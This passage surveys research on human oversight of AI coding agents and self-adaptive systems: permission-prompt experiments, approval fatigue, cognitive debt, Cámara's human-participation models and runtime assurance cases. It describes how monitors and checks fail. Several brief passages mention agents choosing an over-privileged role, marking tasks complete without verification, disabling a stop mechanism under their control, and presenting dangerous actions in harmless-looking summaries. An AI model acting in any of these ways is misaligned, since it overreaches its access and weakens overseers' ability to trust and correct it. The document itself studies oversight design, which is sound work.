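A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in an environment set up for the purpose. The testers knew that it was a study and that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran.

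The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 per cent. An automated check, which examines each action before the agent carries it out, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only 6 that the check let through. Both blocked 137 commands, and neither blocked the remaining 110.

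| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

On these figures, having a person review the commands that the check misses would raise the share stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. Testers caught 15 per cent of the commands that the check also blocked, but only 5 per cent of those it missed (6 of 116). If their mistakes had been unrelated to the check's, they would have caught about 16. The commands that the check missed were apparently harder for people to catch too.

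Testers also did worse in longer sessions. They stopped about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early on, but about 5 per cent after 50 or more earlier prompts, a decline often called approval fatigue. The check's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures compare different people rather than the same people as they tired. Testers who reached 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start. Still, the decline is what one would expect from the vigilance research.

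The 13.6 per cent is not a reliable estimate for developers in general. The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose, and someone whose own database is at stake may read more carefully. But people usually take more care when they know they are being evaluated, and developers at work are often distracted. Each tester saw only one altered prompt, so the experiment also can't show whether about one in seven is consistently careful or all of them are careful only occasionally. If some people are consistently careful, a company could choose them as reviewers.

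The company that ran the comparison makes both the agent and the check, and it announced the check as the new default in the same post. It does not report what share of harmless commands the check blocked. This matters because a check that blocked every command would have scored 100 per cent and been useless. One customer, the payroll company Gusto, saw at least one block in about 10 per cent of its sessions, but that figure includes both justified and mistaken blocks. These limitations are unlikely to account for all of the gap between 14 and 89 per cent, but they leave it unclear how much interruption comes with the higher figure.

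Evidence from real work supports the same conclusion, but more weakly. Anthropic looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Among these, 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check included damage the user hadn't explicitly asked for, on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. But users had chosen their own settings, and those who kept manual approval may have done so because they were working on systems where more could go wrong.

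### Fewer and larger questions

Users of Claude Code approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users approve by reflex, though it accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. The approval rate alone can't show how carefully users review prompts, because even a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent of them if one in a thousand were dangerous.

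How often users bypass the prompts is better evidence. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without asking, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off completely.

The same users reject 39 per cent of the plans that the agent submits for approval before it starts work. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) explains that users sometimes stop paying attention to repeated prompts, and that approving a plan moves their oversight from single steps to the overall strategy, where they most want to use their judgment.

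The shop's faulty repair shows why a plan may be easier to judge than individual actions. Suppose the agent needs 60 approvals to fix the amounts that the checkout page recorded in cents. The owner sees requests to open a file, run a script and run the tests, and none of them looks wrong. If she spends three minutes in total, each request gets three seconds. A plan to "divide every stored amount by 100" puts the mistake in one sentence, and she could spend all three minutes on it. Even if she knows nothing about shell commands, she knows that she sells to Japan, where prices have no cents.

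Asking fewer, larger questions is a sensible response to approval fatigue, but the two rates don't prove that it works. A user who rejects a plan may prefer another approach or have changed her mind. The 39 per cent rate suggests that people read plans and have opinions about them. It doesn't show how many dangerous plans they would catch, because the experiment put its dangerous commands in prompts rather than plans. Asking the same questions less often wouldn't be enough, since the testers missed five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session.

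An agent can also make mistakes in carrying out a sound plan. In one internal case that Anthropic reports, someone asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing data, and it chose a role with full administrative control of the account. A plan that said "set up billing access" would have looked fine, but the automated check caught the mismatch. This suggests having people review the plan and software check the individual commands, since each is better at that part of the job.

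Even then, some of Bainbridge's problem returns. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. By then the agent may have worked alone for hours, and the user has to judge an action just after several others were blocked, without having followed the agent's recent work. The post also recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. This is reasonable, but it leaves the most consequential commands to the kind of reviewer who did so badly in the experiment. Any system that chooses when to ask a person for approval has to account for how prepared that person will be to judge the action.

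### What experienced users do

An earlier study of the same product, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), gives a more favourable account of people who stop approving each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of them, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 per cent of turns (stretches of work from when the agent starts until it next stops), compared with 5 per cent for new users.

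Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people oversee agents. Beginners approve every step, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work, watch it, and step in when something goes wrong. The field calls this moving from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop". In Anthropic's view, effective oversight means being in a position to intervene when it matters, and requiring people to approve every action would add friction without necessarily making anything safer.

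The same figures are also consistent with oversight weakening. The published rates are averages over all users and sessions, so they don't show that the people who approve automatically are the ones who interrupt. Suppose 40 per cent of experienced users' turns run on automatic approval. The average interruption rate would be 9 per cent if users interrupted 12 per cent of the turns they approve by hand and 4.5 per cent of the automatic ones, which would mean they supervise automatic turns less. It would also be 9 per cent if they interrupted 7 per cent of the manual turns and 12 per cent of the automatic ones, which would mean they supervise automatic turns more.

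Users' reasons for interrupting an agent don't establish how well they review its work. In 32 per cent of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrected the agent. In another 17 per cent, the agent was slow, had hung or was doing too much. Smaller shares came from users who had got enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. If the same proportions hold for experienced users, they correct the agent or add context in about 3 turns out of 100. Stopping a harmful action was not among the common reasons, though some of the corrections may have stopped one.

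The study gives other possible explanations for the changes. Experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more human input. Claude Code required manual approval by default, so part of the rise in automatic approval may just reflect users finding the setting. Users who reach 750 sessions are also those who liked the product enough to keep using it.

Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the most challenging tasks doubled. People may have intervened less because the agent needed less help. But Claude judged which sessions had succeeded, so a session with a fault that the user overlooked could have been counted as a success. Among companies that build their own agents on Anthropic's models, a person was involved in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks and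 67 per cent on highly complex ones. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, but this means that people are least involved in the work that is hardest to check.

If people who approve each command catch only 5 to 17 per cent of the dangerous ones, as in the August experiment, users lose little protection when they stop approving commands individually. Describing that change as a "thinning out" of oversight assumes that the earlier approvals were effective. It matters more whether watching and interrupting works, which neither study measured. An experiment could test this by planting a dangerous action in the middle of a long automatic session and counting how many experienced users stop it in time. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, so users would often have to act quickly. The longest 0.1 per cent of turns last over 40 minutes, beyond the half-hour that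 Bainbridge gave as the limit of human vigilance.

### Losing understanding of one's own code

To catch a mistake, a reviewer needs both attention and an understanding of the system. Developers who accept a lot of generated code may gradually stop understanding their own software, which is usually called cognitive debt. The team works faster at first, but later somebody has to change or repair code that nobody really knows. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) applies the term to whole teams. A team needs enough shared understanding of a large system to change it safely, even though no one person has ever understood all of it. With AI, that shared understanding can fall behind faster, and the gap is harder to detect.

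Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, measured the loss in individuals. They had 54 computer science students build a web version of a noughts and crosses variant. One group used an agent that edited their files directly. The other used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so those students had to write or adapt the code themselves. The students then answered 12 questions about their own code, seeing only the snippets included in the questions, and extended it without the agent.

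People who used the agent finished the game faster and more accurately than the chatbot group, but they scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on understanding it, a large difference by the usual convention. They were only slightly better at extending the code, even though they had started from better code, and they did worse once the researchers adjusted for that advantage.

Reviewing the agent's changes closely also seems to help students answer the questions, though less than writing the code themselves. The seven students who accepted changes file by file averaged 78 per cent, compared with 62 per cent for the six who let changes through automatically by typing their next request. Students who wrote their own code averaged higher than either group. Both reviewing groups were tiny, however, and the students who accepted changes file by file already knew more about web programming.

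With the chatbot, students who knew more built better games, but with the agent, everyone's game was about equally good. Students who knew more still understood their code better when they used the agent, so a manager who looked only at the finished games couldn't have told which students were fit to supervise it.

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) reports an experiment closer to the reviewer's actual task of finding faults. The 35 participants included students, academic staff and professional developers. Each wrote one short piece of Java code alone and another with a chatbot. For a third piece, they read only a description, and the code came from a public library or a language model. The researchers then planted errors in all three pieces, such as changing a plus sign to a minus, and asked the participants to find them.

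| Code | Errors found | Typical time per error found |
|---|---|---|
| Self-written | 88.5% | 32.5 seconds |
| Written with the chatbot | 80.0% | 41.6 seconds |
| Not seen before | 66.9% | 87.2 seconds |

On this evidence, developers understand code they produced with a chatbot moderately less well than code they wrote themselves, but much better than code they have never seen. The chatbot cut the average programming time from 24.7 minutes to 14.5. Each piece of code had four planted errors, and chatbot users missed about a third of an error more than those who programmed without it. Saving ten minutes justifies that in a script that renames photos, but perhaps not in one that calculates customers' invoices.

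The gap might be smaller for real faults. Participants said they had found 59 per cent of the errors in their own code because they remembered the original, compared with 34 per cent in the generated code. Memory helps people spot later changes to their code, but it helps much less with mistakes they made when writing it. On the other hand, the pieces of code were short and the test came on the same day, and several participants expected the gap to grow in bigger tasks.

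People didn't make up for weaker understanding with more testing. Screen recordings showed no obvious difference in how they checked the two kinds of code, and ten said they had checked the generated code only superficially. One said "That's a problem for my future self" after describing how they stopped once the tests passed.

Developers also do not reliably notice the problem. Of the 33 who rated their understanding of both pieces before searching for errors, 18 gave both the same rating. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), 20 developers had to react to a touch signal while studying unfamiliar code, a standard way to measure mental load. Their reactions were 11.2 per cent slower with AI help, which indicates a higher load, but they rated the work as no harder. The higher load lasted into a later test without AI. Supervisors may therefore be poor judges of whether they are coping.

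Results from other small studies are mixed. Oertel and colleagues cite an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which 52 developers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those with AI assistance scored lower on a quiz afterwards, especially if they had let the AI write the code. A study of 21 people found no major difference in comprehension with and without AI, although the developers who let the AI lead struggled once they had to work without it. In another study, of 15 people, an AI assistant improved performance but not comprehension, though those who checked its work often understood more.

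*Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a study of professionals, links incomplete checking to understanding the code less and feeling less ownership of it. The study concludes that being senior doesn't reliably make someone good at working with AI. It also found that shared team conventions can help. If every payment module in a company follows the same structure, a developer can find her way around one she has never read.

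These results support only part of Bainbridge's prediction. She was mainly concerned with skills decaying over months and years. Most of the experiments with developers lasted a few hours and tested whether people understood code they had just produced, which a good programmer can fail to do. Shen and Tamkin's study did examine skill, but it measured how well people learn something new, not how fast professionals lose what they know.

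Teams can't rely on working software, passing tests and on-time features as signs that they have little cognitive debt. According to *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026), a review of practitioners' accounts, code review detects the problem only if reviewers ask about the reasoning behind a change as well as its behaviour. Some practitioners limit the size of each change, or require developers to show that they understand a change before it is merged. Others ask an AI to explain the code, but a plausible explanation doesn't necessarily give them a lasting understanding of it.

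Requiring people to show their understanding may work partly because they expect to be asked. In memory experiments that Oertel and colleagues describe, people who handed part of a task to a device did better at the task but remembered less in a surprise test. This loss almost disappeared when they knew about the test beforehand. Nobody has yet shown the same effect in programming. Cámara (2026), in *Rethinking Software Development as a Self-Adaptive Socio-Technical System*, goes further and proposes sometimes involving a person when agents could finish alone, solely to maintain the team's understanding.

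Developers could also apply Bainbridge's suggestion of a little manual control in every shift by writing some of the code themselves. Based on the times from the Java experiment, writing one task in five by hand would raise the average time per task from 14.5 minutes to about 16.5, an increase of 14 per cent. It is unknown whether one in five would be enough.

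## Deciding when a person should step in

A developer who writes some of the code by hand keeps her skills but loses the time an agent would have saved. Any use of people in a self-adaptive system involves a similar trade-off. The designers can settle it in advance, or the managing system can evaluate it for each decision.

*If a System is Learning to Self-adapt, Who's Teaching?* (Elkhatib and Elhabbash, 2021) argued that the hardest problem for self-adaptation was keeping people involved just enough to steer it. Machine learning was making it easy to leave people out, but some tasks still needed them. For example, a person could see that a factory's figures were odd because its workers were on strike, or judge whether a plan was fair. The paper didn't say when a system should request such help. The MAPE-K loop doesn't specify this either. *Human–machine Teaming with Small Unmanned Aerial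 Systems in a MAPE-K Environment* (2024) points out that the loop supports fully autonomous behaviour but doesn't explicitly cover how people and machines interact, although they work at different speeds.

### When asking someone is worth the wait

Cámara, Moreno and Garlan, in *Reasoning about Human Participation in Self-Adaptive Systems*, treat an operator as part of the system, with properties that a planner can include in its calculations. Opportunity is whether she can do the task at all, for example because she is on site and not busy. Willingness covers passing conditions, such as stress, that affect whether she carries the task through. Capability covers lasting ones, such as training. If she has the opportunity, then

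chance of success = willingness × capability.

Suppose the online shop's order database fails. An automatic repair takes 2 minutes and works 60 per cent of the time. An engineer takes 15 minutes. She is 95 per cent likely to complete the repair and 95 per cent likely to do it correctly, so she succeeds about 90 per cent of the time. A failed repair of either kind damages the database further, and an outside specialist then needs another 60 minutes. The expected outage is the time the first repair takes, plus 60 minutes times the chance that it fails.

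| Who repairs the database | Chance of success | Expected outage |
|---|---|---|
| The software | 60% | 26 minutes |
| The engineer, at her desk | 90% | 21 minutes |
| The engineer, under stress (willingness 80%) | 76% | 29 minutes |
| The engineer, ten minutes away | 90% | 31 minutes |

The system should call the engineer if she is at her desk and calm, and otherwise run the automatic repair. But if a failed automatic repair would do no damage, the system should always try it first and call the engineer only if it fails. If she is at her desk, the expected outage would then be only about 10 minutes. So whether a mistake can be undone may matter more than whether the engineer or the automatic repair is better at the task.

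Cámara and colleagues applied their model to software that collects sensor data from renewable energy plants. The system needs another machine when new devices join and the existing machines are full. An automatic procedure adds capacity for 80 requests a second, but it can only assign new devices to the new machine. An operator can also redistribute the old devices, which adds capacity for 150 requests a second at the same running cost but takes longer. If the operator's attempt fails, the system falls back on the automatic procedure after 50 seconds.

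Cámara and colleagues modelled the situation as a game between two players. The system and its operator together try to get the highest total utility, while the environment tries to keep it low, although in this example the environment only advances the clock. A model checker calculated the best strategy for many combinations of operator training and stress. That strategy involved the operator in 45 per cent of the combinations, and never when her training was below 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The threshold comes from their own formula, which divides any training value under 0.4 by three. The 45 per cent is a share of the combinations they tested, so it doesn't predict how often a real plant should call its operator.

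Choosing the better strategy each time gave an average utility of 118.2, which is 4.8 per cent higher than always using the automatic procedure (112.8) and 3.1 per cent higher than always asking the operator first (114.7). Cámara and colleagues report a gain of almost 8 per cent for both, but they calculated this from the average gap between the better and the worse strategy in each situation, which is larger than the gain over either fixed strategy.

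The model also requires a measure of the operator's stress, which is harder to obtain than server load, and it assumes that the operator shares the system's goals. No operators took part in the tests. Still, the model gives designers a way to state when they expect a person to help. *Evaluating Trade-Offs of Human Involvement in Self-Adaptive Systems*, a later chapter by the same three researchers and a fourth (Cámara, Garlan and colleagues), argues that operators' involvement should itself be adaptive.

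The system can also make an operator more likely to succeed by preparing her before it gives her a task. An operator who is suddenly interrupted may not understand the context of her new task. In *Hey! Preparing Humans to do Tasks in Self-adaptive Systems* (Li, Cámara and colleagues, 2021), the system decides whether to warn her beforehand and in what form, taking into account that she may ignore the message.

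### Changing the arrangement around the software

In the sensor network, the system chooses between a person and a program for one task. In September 2026, Cámara proposed extending this idea to software development as a whole. In his proposal, the arrangement for revising a project's requirements, design, code and tests can itself be adapted. This arrangement covers which people and agents take part, what each is responsible for, how much authority and information they have, and who checks their work.

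The two kinds of change affect each other. If test results conflict, the development system might bring in an independent reviewer, whose findings lead to a different change in the code. Cámara leaves open whether the system should use rules, planning or learning to make such choices.

His example is an online service that must let customers delete their personal data but is also required to keep transaction records. He models the work as a Markov decision process with four stages and two choices at each stage.

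| Stage | Leaner choice | Richer choice | A reason for the richer choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explore | The agent works alone | The agent consults a person | Nobody has explained why some records must stay |
| Implement | A general-purpose agent | A specialist agent | The task is high-risk |
| Verify | Standard checks | Independent verification | The company needs stronger assurance |
| Review | The agents finish alone | A person walks through the change | The team must understand a critical change |

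The best choice changed when the task's ambiguity, its risk or the participants' abilities changed, even if the goals stayed the same, and it also changed when only the goals did. Adapting the arrangement could work better than keeping it fixed, but when saving resources mattered most, leaving everything to the agents could be adequate. In other cases, the model selected a human walkthrough even though the checks had passed and the agents could have finished alone.

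All the probabilities and costs are synthetic, so these results show what can follow from such a model, not what usually happens in a company. The result about walkthroughs depends on how much the company values the team's understanding of a change, and somebody has to supply that value. If a walkthrough takes one hour and raises the chance that the team understands the change from 40 to 90 per cent, it is worthwhile when the company values that understanding at more than two hours of work, however well the tests went. Cámara didn't measure understanding, and plans to study it with real developers.

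### Four arrangements for oversight

Most companies will choose an arrangement simpler than Cámara's and settle on it before the work begins. The main options differ in how long the system waits, what happens if an action can't be undone, and how much human attention they require.

| Arrangement | Delay | Irreversible actions | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | At every step | A person can stop them beforehand | Constant, for many small decisions |
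| Approval at checkpoints | At a few steps | A person can stop those that the rules pick out | Occasional, with more time for each |
| Monitoring with a right to interrupt | None until someone intervenes | A person may be too late | Continuous watching |
| Limits set in advance | None within the limits | The limits must rule them out | Before and after the work |

Suppose an agent needs 60 actions to repair the shop's software, two of them irreversible, and the owner takes three minutes to notice and answer each request for approval. Approving every action adds three hours to the work, while approving only the two irreversible ones adds six minutes. The longer delay might not add much protection, because the testers in Anthropic's experiment stopped only about one in seven dangerous commands.

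Checkpoints depend on rules that pick out which actions need a person's approval. Singapore's guidance on AI agents suggests asking for approval of high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and anything beyond limits the user has set. A program can recognise a payment above 1,000 euros or the deletion of a table, but it has more trouble recognising that dividing every price by 100 is high-stakes, because the command looks much like any other edit. A good checkpoint also lets the person change the proposal. If the owner can add "except for orders in yen", she doesn't have to reject the whole repair.

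Monitoring works best when harm builds up slowly and the person can reverse it. An agent that takes one action a second will take 60 in a minute, before most people have worked out what the first few did. The stop mechanism must also be outside the agent's control, or the agent could disable it.

Stopping isn't always safe. If the owner interrupts the repair when half the stored prices are in cents and half in euros, the shop may be worse off than if the repair had finished or never started. Engineers can reduce this risk by grouping related actions so that the system can reverse them together. They can also provide milder measures than a full stop, such as slowing the agent down or cutting off its access to sensitive data while somebody investigates.

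### Oversight before the agent acts

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that the last arrangement, limits set in advance, requires a good deal from people if it is to be more than a formality, even though it seems to require the least.

In one example, the head of a research group has an agent that answers routine messages and accepts or declines meetings, handling dozens of items an hour. Approving each one herself would defeat the agent's purpose. Yet over a week the agent might turn away a disproportionate number of students, because they tend to ask for supervision at short notice. Each refusal is reasonable, since the slot was already taken, but she would reject the pattern if she saw it. Neither approving actions one at a time nor having a checkpoint for unusual ones would catch this.

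Baum and colleagues want the person overseeing an agent to write a "normative agenda" before the agent starts. The agenda states the purposes of the work, what the agent may and may not do, what it should consider when no rule settles a case, and when it must hand the decision back. After each period of work, the overseer examines the pattern of the agent's decisions and revises the agenda.

Suppose students send a quarter of a week's requests (15 of 60) but receive 60 per cent of the refusals (12 of 20). She could tell the agent to alert her whenever a group's share of refusals is more than twice its share of requests. That rule would catch the pattern the following week, but only after she had discovered it herself and 12 students had gone without a meeting. Setting limits in advance therefore works better where early mistakes are small and easy to repair.

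The arrangement also has technical requirements. The software has to represent reasons that can outweigh each other, because a flat list of rules can't express when supervising a student matters more than an existing appointment. Its records have to show patterns across many decisions in a form people can read. Revisions have to take effect before the next round of work. Baum and colleagues conclude that if a high-risk agent can't meet these conditions, the company should postpone using it.

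They also hold that the person who sets the agenda must answer for any harm her role required her to guard against, even if she did everything properly and couldn't have foreseen it. Answering means explaining what happened, and she is to blame only if she can neither justify nor excuse it. The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that nobody can answer for a harm she had no opportunity to prevent. The reply is that she had an opportunity when she chose her precautions. That is persuasive for a duty to explain, which is a light burden, but it would be less persuasive for a duty to pay compensation, which Baum and colleagues treat as a separate question. If the software failed to follow a reasonable agenda, its provider must answer for the failure.

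Baum and colleagues accept that written agendas and regular inspections can satisfy an auditor without changing anything. They argue philosophically and do not test whether people are better at inspecting patterns than at approving actions. Inspection at least avoids the time pressure, since the overseer can examine a week of refusals when they have time.

### What a system can do and what it may do

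*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from ExxonMobil, describes an agent's autonomy with two five-level scales, one for what the agent can do and one for what the company permits. Engineers often use a single scale, which automatically ranks a more capable agent as more independent. At the lowest level of permission, people call the software for single tasks. At the second, it only gives advice, and at the third, it acts under supervision. At the fourth, people set goals and limits without supervising the steps, and at the fifth, they set only policies.

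An agent's capability determines the highest permission level it could receive. Reviewers then assess the risk at that level and, if it is too high, lower the level until the risk is acceptable. If even the lowest level is too risky, the company must redesign the application.

The company runs two of its systems one level of autonomy below what they are capable of. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could do this unsupervised, but a badly chosen repair job can corrupt other data without anyone noticing, so a person approves consequential actions. The other answers engineers' questions about oil wells, drawing on about 20,000 field reports a year. It only gives advice, because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down a well.

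Zheng and colleagues present these cases as evidence that the framework manages risk, but they give no error rates before or after the restrictions. The cases show that reviewers can apply the scales. Restricting a system to giving advice protects the wells only if engineers catch bad advice, which automation bias makes less certain than the scale suggests.

### Earning authority and losing it

Limits set on an agent at launch may be too strict a year later, or too loose after an update. Engineers can instead adjust the agent's authority based on its record, relaxing approval requirements as evidence of good performance accumulates and restoring them when results get worse.

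Khan and Kumar K S (2026), in *Soei*, propose such a scheme for coding agents. It treats an agent's report that a task is done as an unverified claim until independent evidence supports it.

| Level | What the agent may do | What people do | Main evidence required |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Propose code | Apply every change | None |
| L1 | Edit files | Approve the steps | A record of which edits succeeded, and the share of work left unchecked |
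| L2 | Finish work without approval of each step | Review unverified or disputed work | Every claim verified or marked as unverified |
| L3 | Run several agents that build on each other's work | Audit samples | A record of the exact file versions each agent used |
| L4 | Merge and deploy within a policy | Set the policy and review audits | Independent tests of results, and signed records of where each change came from |

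An agent earns a level for one class of task at a time. It loses the level automatically if its results cross a threshold, for example because a new version of its model leaves more work unchecked.

Khan and Kumar K S analysed 45 real coding sessions with 20,577 tool operations to see how far agents were from such standards. They estimate that no check followed the last edit in 23.4 per cent of the episodes in which the agent edited code. Of 322 to-do items that the agent marked as complete after editing, only 136, or 42 per cent, had a check between the edit and being marked complete. Their proposed target for L3 is at least 95 per cent.

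The sessions came from one developer using one product, and the analysis missed any tests the developer ran outside the agent. The real rates could be quite different elsewhere. More seriously, the prototype records that a check ran but not whether it passed, so a failed test counts as proof. Khan and Kumar K S put fixing this first on their list of improvements. The levels are still a proposal, because they haven't yet built the part that would grant or withdraw authority.

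Evidence of this kind accumulates slowly for rare failures. An agent that completes 300 tasks without a serious mistake could still have a failure rate of one in 100, since an agent with that rate would complete 300 tasks without one about 5 per cent of the time. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 tasks without a serious mistake. If the company replaces the model every two months, much of that evidence concerns a version no longer in use.

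Withdrawing authority from the system also brings back Bainbridge's problem, because the work returns to people who may be out of practice. A company that plans for automatic demotion therefore has to keep somebody ready to take over.

### Who decides what people see

All these designs need information to decide when to involve a person, and much of it comes from the system that the person is supposed to oversee. Some signs of trouble are easy to record, such as a failed test or a disagreement between agents. Cámara lists others that are harder to observe, including unclear requirements, rising risk and a team's fading understanding of its code. If the system underestimates the risk, it doesn't alert anyone, and nobody learns that it should have.

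A system that decides when to involve a person may also choose how to present the case. In *Reasoning about When to Provide Explanation for Human-involved Self-Adaptive Systems*, Li, Cámara and colleagues (2020) let the system decide when to give an explanation. This can spare an operator needless interruptions, but an error in the system's view of the situation can then affect both whether she hears about a problem and what she hears. An attacker could exploit this by getting the system to write a harmless-looking summary of a dangerous action.

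Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions, of which 20 are harmful. It refers 200 to a person, including 12 of the harmful ones. She stops all 12, but the other eight go through without her seeing them. Auditing a random 1 per cent of the decisions she never saw would have about an 8 per cent chance of including at least one of the eight. For an even chance, she would have to audit about 800, four times as many as the system referred to her. Small random samples are good at finding common mistakes, but they can't be the main protection against rare and serious ones.

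In some cases, it is safer to base the decision to involve a person on facts that don't depend on the system's own judgement. A separate program can require a person's approval for every deletion of customer data or every change to the monitoring code, whether or not the system considers it risky. Such a rule will stop some harmless actions and miss dangers that nobody thought of, but the system can't avoid it by misjudging a case, as long as it can't edit the program. Reviewers should also be able to read the original records directly, because they can't tell from the system's summary alone what it leaves out.

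The system evaluates every situation against its goals, so a flaw in the goals themselves will never trigger a referral. Elkhatib and Elhabbash give people the job of checking regularly whether the goals are still valid. The shop's planner shows pages without pictures every evening because the owner never mentioned the quality of the pages. It is fast, cheap and within its limits, so no alarm will go off, and the owner has to schedule the review herself.

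## Building the safety case for a system that keeps changing

A self-adaptive system may change itself thousands of times between reviews of its goals. If a failure could injure people or destroy expensive equipment, a company often has to justify in advance why these changes are acceptable. It does this in an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a given use. Companies write assurance cases for nuclear plants, medical devices, air traffic control and defence systems.

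An assurance case breaks one large claim into smaller ones until there is evidence for each. *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of heating software, where the top claim is that the software is safe at all times. That claim rests on three others: that the control function is safe, supported by simulation; that the monitoring function is safe, supported by testing; and that the two are independent, supported by a formal proof. An examiner can accept this argument because the software that passed the tests is the software that will run in the building.

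### What change does to the argument

*Accountable partial understanding* (2026) points out that traditional assurance cases assume a fairly stable system, fairly stable evidence and people who manage each change. A self-adaptive system can violate all of these assumptions within a minute. If the online shop's owner had an assurance case that described her software at launch, it could soon be out of date.

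| Part of the case | Content at launch | What undermines it |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | Version 1 is acceptable for the shop's normal traffic | Retraining produces version 2 |
| Test evidence | Four servers with full pages passed every test | The planner switches to light pages |
| Assumption | One server handles 60 requests a second | Videos cut this to 45 |
| Inspection | An engineer read the rules and found no fault | The fraud model follows learned weights that nobody wrote |
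| Change control | An engineer re-examines the case before each change | The next change comes in a minute |

Explanation methods recover only part of what a learned model does, so evidence about the model has to come mainly from testing its behaviour, and those tests have to be repeated after each change.

Updating the safety case by hand is slow. A survey cited in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) found that companies maintain their cases largely by hand, at high cost and with frequent errors. Engineers also tend to overestimate how much of the argument a change affects, so they re-examine claims that are still sound. One alternative is to have the system produce new evidence whenever it changes. Another is to restrict its changes so tightly that the original case covers them all.

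### Evidence produced while the system runs

Calinescu and colleagues took the first approach in a method called ENTRUST. The managing system doesn't change, so engineers can verify it before launch. Evidence about a configuration has to be added later, once the managing system has chosen it.

Their main example is an unmanned underwater vehicle that measures a property of the sea, such as salinity, with three sensors. It can switch each sensor on or off and change its speed. For every 10 metres it travels, it must take at least 20 sufficiently accurate measurements and use no more than 120 joules to run its sensors. Among the options that meet both requirements, it should choose the one with the lowest weighted sum of energy use and travel time. If it can't find an acceptable option within two seconds of a change, it must stop.

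Before launch, the engineers model the four steps of the MAPE loop. A model checker called UPPAAL examines every state the model can reach and proves general properties, for instance that the loop never gets stuck and that it carries out every plan it makes. It also proves that the vehicle will stop when it should. A second model describes the sensors and leaves blank the values that will change, such as how often each sensor takes a measurement.

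The engineers then fill in a reusable template for the assurance case. They add the proof of the stopping rule at once and put placeholders under the requirements on measurements, energy and cost.

The system fills them in during the mission. Suppose the vehicle is travelling at 2.8 metres a second with sensors 2 and 3 switched on, each taking four measurements a second. It covers 10 metres in 3.6 seconds and takes about 29 measurements, enough of which are accurate. If sensor 3 then slows to one measurement a second, the vehicle takes about 18 measurements over the same distance, and only 13 of them are accurate enough.

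The monitor enters the new rate in the sensor model. PRISM, the probabilistic model checker, computes the expected measurements and energy use for 147 options (seven sensor combinations at each of 21 speeds). The system discards those that break a limit and picks the most efficient of the rest, which is sensors 1 and 2 at 3.2 metres a second. It then fills in the safety case's placeholders with PRISM's results and stores the completed case. An auditor can later look up why the vehicle was in that configuration, and in a supervised system a person can read the case before approving a major change.

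The other case study is a currency-trading system based on one that a European broker uses. It combines six services, such as market data and order placement, with a choice of two suppliers for each, which gives 64 combinations. A run must succeed with a probability of at least 0.9 and take no more than five seconds of service time. If the system finds no acceptable combination within two seconds, it skips the order to avoid trading on stale data. When the reliability of one market-data service fell from 0.976 to 0.9, the system switched to a supplier with a reliability of 0.995. This left enough margin to use a faster but slightly less reliable service elsewhere.

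In the simulated failures, ENTRUST chose an acceptable configuration whenever one existed and stopped the vehicle when none did. A vehicle with fixed settings would have taken only 7 to 15 of its 20 required measurements during the faults. UPPAAL typically took several minutes, and always less than 12, to prove each general property. Checking all the options during operation took less than 1.5 seconds for the vehicle and less than 2 seconds for the trading system.

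The trading system therefore cannot grow much. With three suppliers for each service, it would have 729 options, and checking them at 30 milliseconds each would take about 22 seconds. It would reach its two-second limit after every change and stop trading. Calinescu and colleagues consider this version of ENTRUST suitable for up to hundreds of options. They expect to extend it with faster techniques, such as storing recent results and checking likely configurations in advance.

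Both tests were simulations run by the method's developers. ENTRUST assumes that the managed system works correctly and that its requirements are right, so the safety case will be complete even if the required 20 measurements are too few to detect a pollution leak.

A software update can change the safety argument itself as well as the values in it. Abeywickrama and colleagues propose a framework for handling such changes, using a nuclear inspection robot as their example. The framework records each claim's assumptions and the effort needed to renew its evidence. If a monitor detects that an assumption no longer holds, or if confidence in a claim drops below a threshold such as 0.95, the software reopens the claim. After an update, it sorts the affected claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, reruns the proofs that take little effort, and leaves the demanding or high-stakes ones to people.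 So far they have built only the part used before launch, including a tool that rewrites the argument when PRISM's results change.

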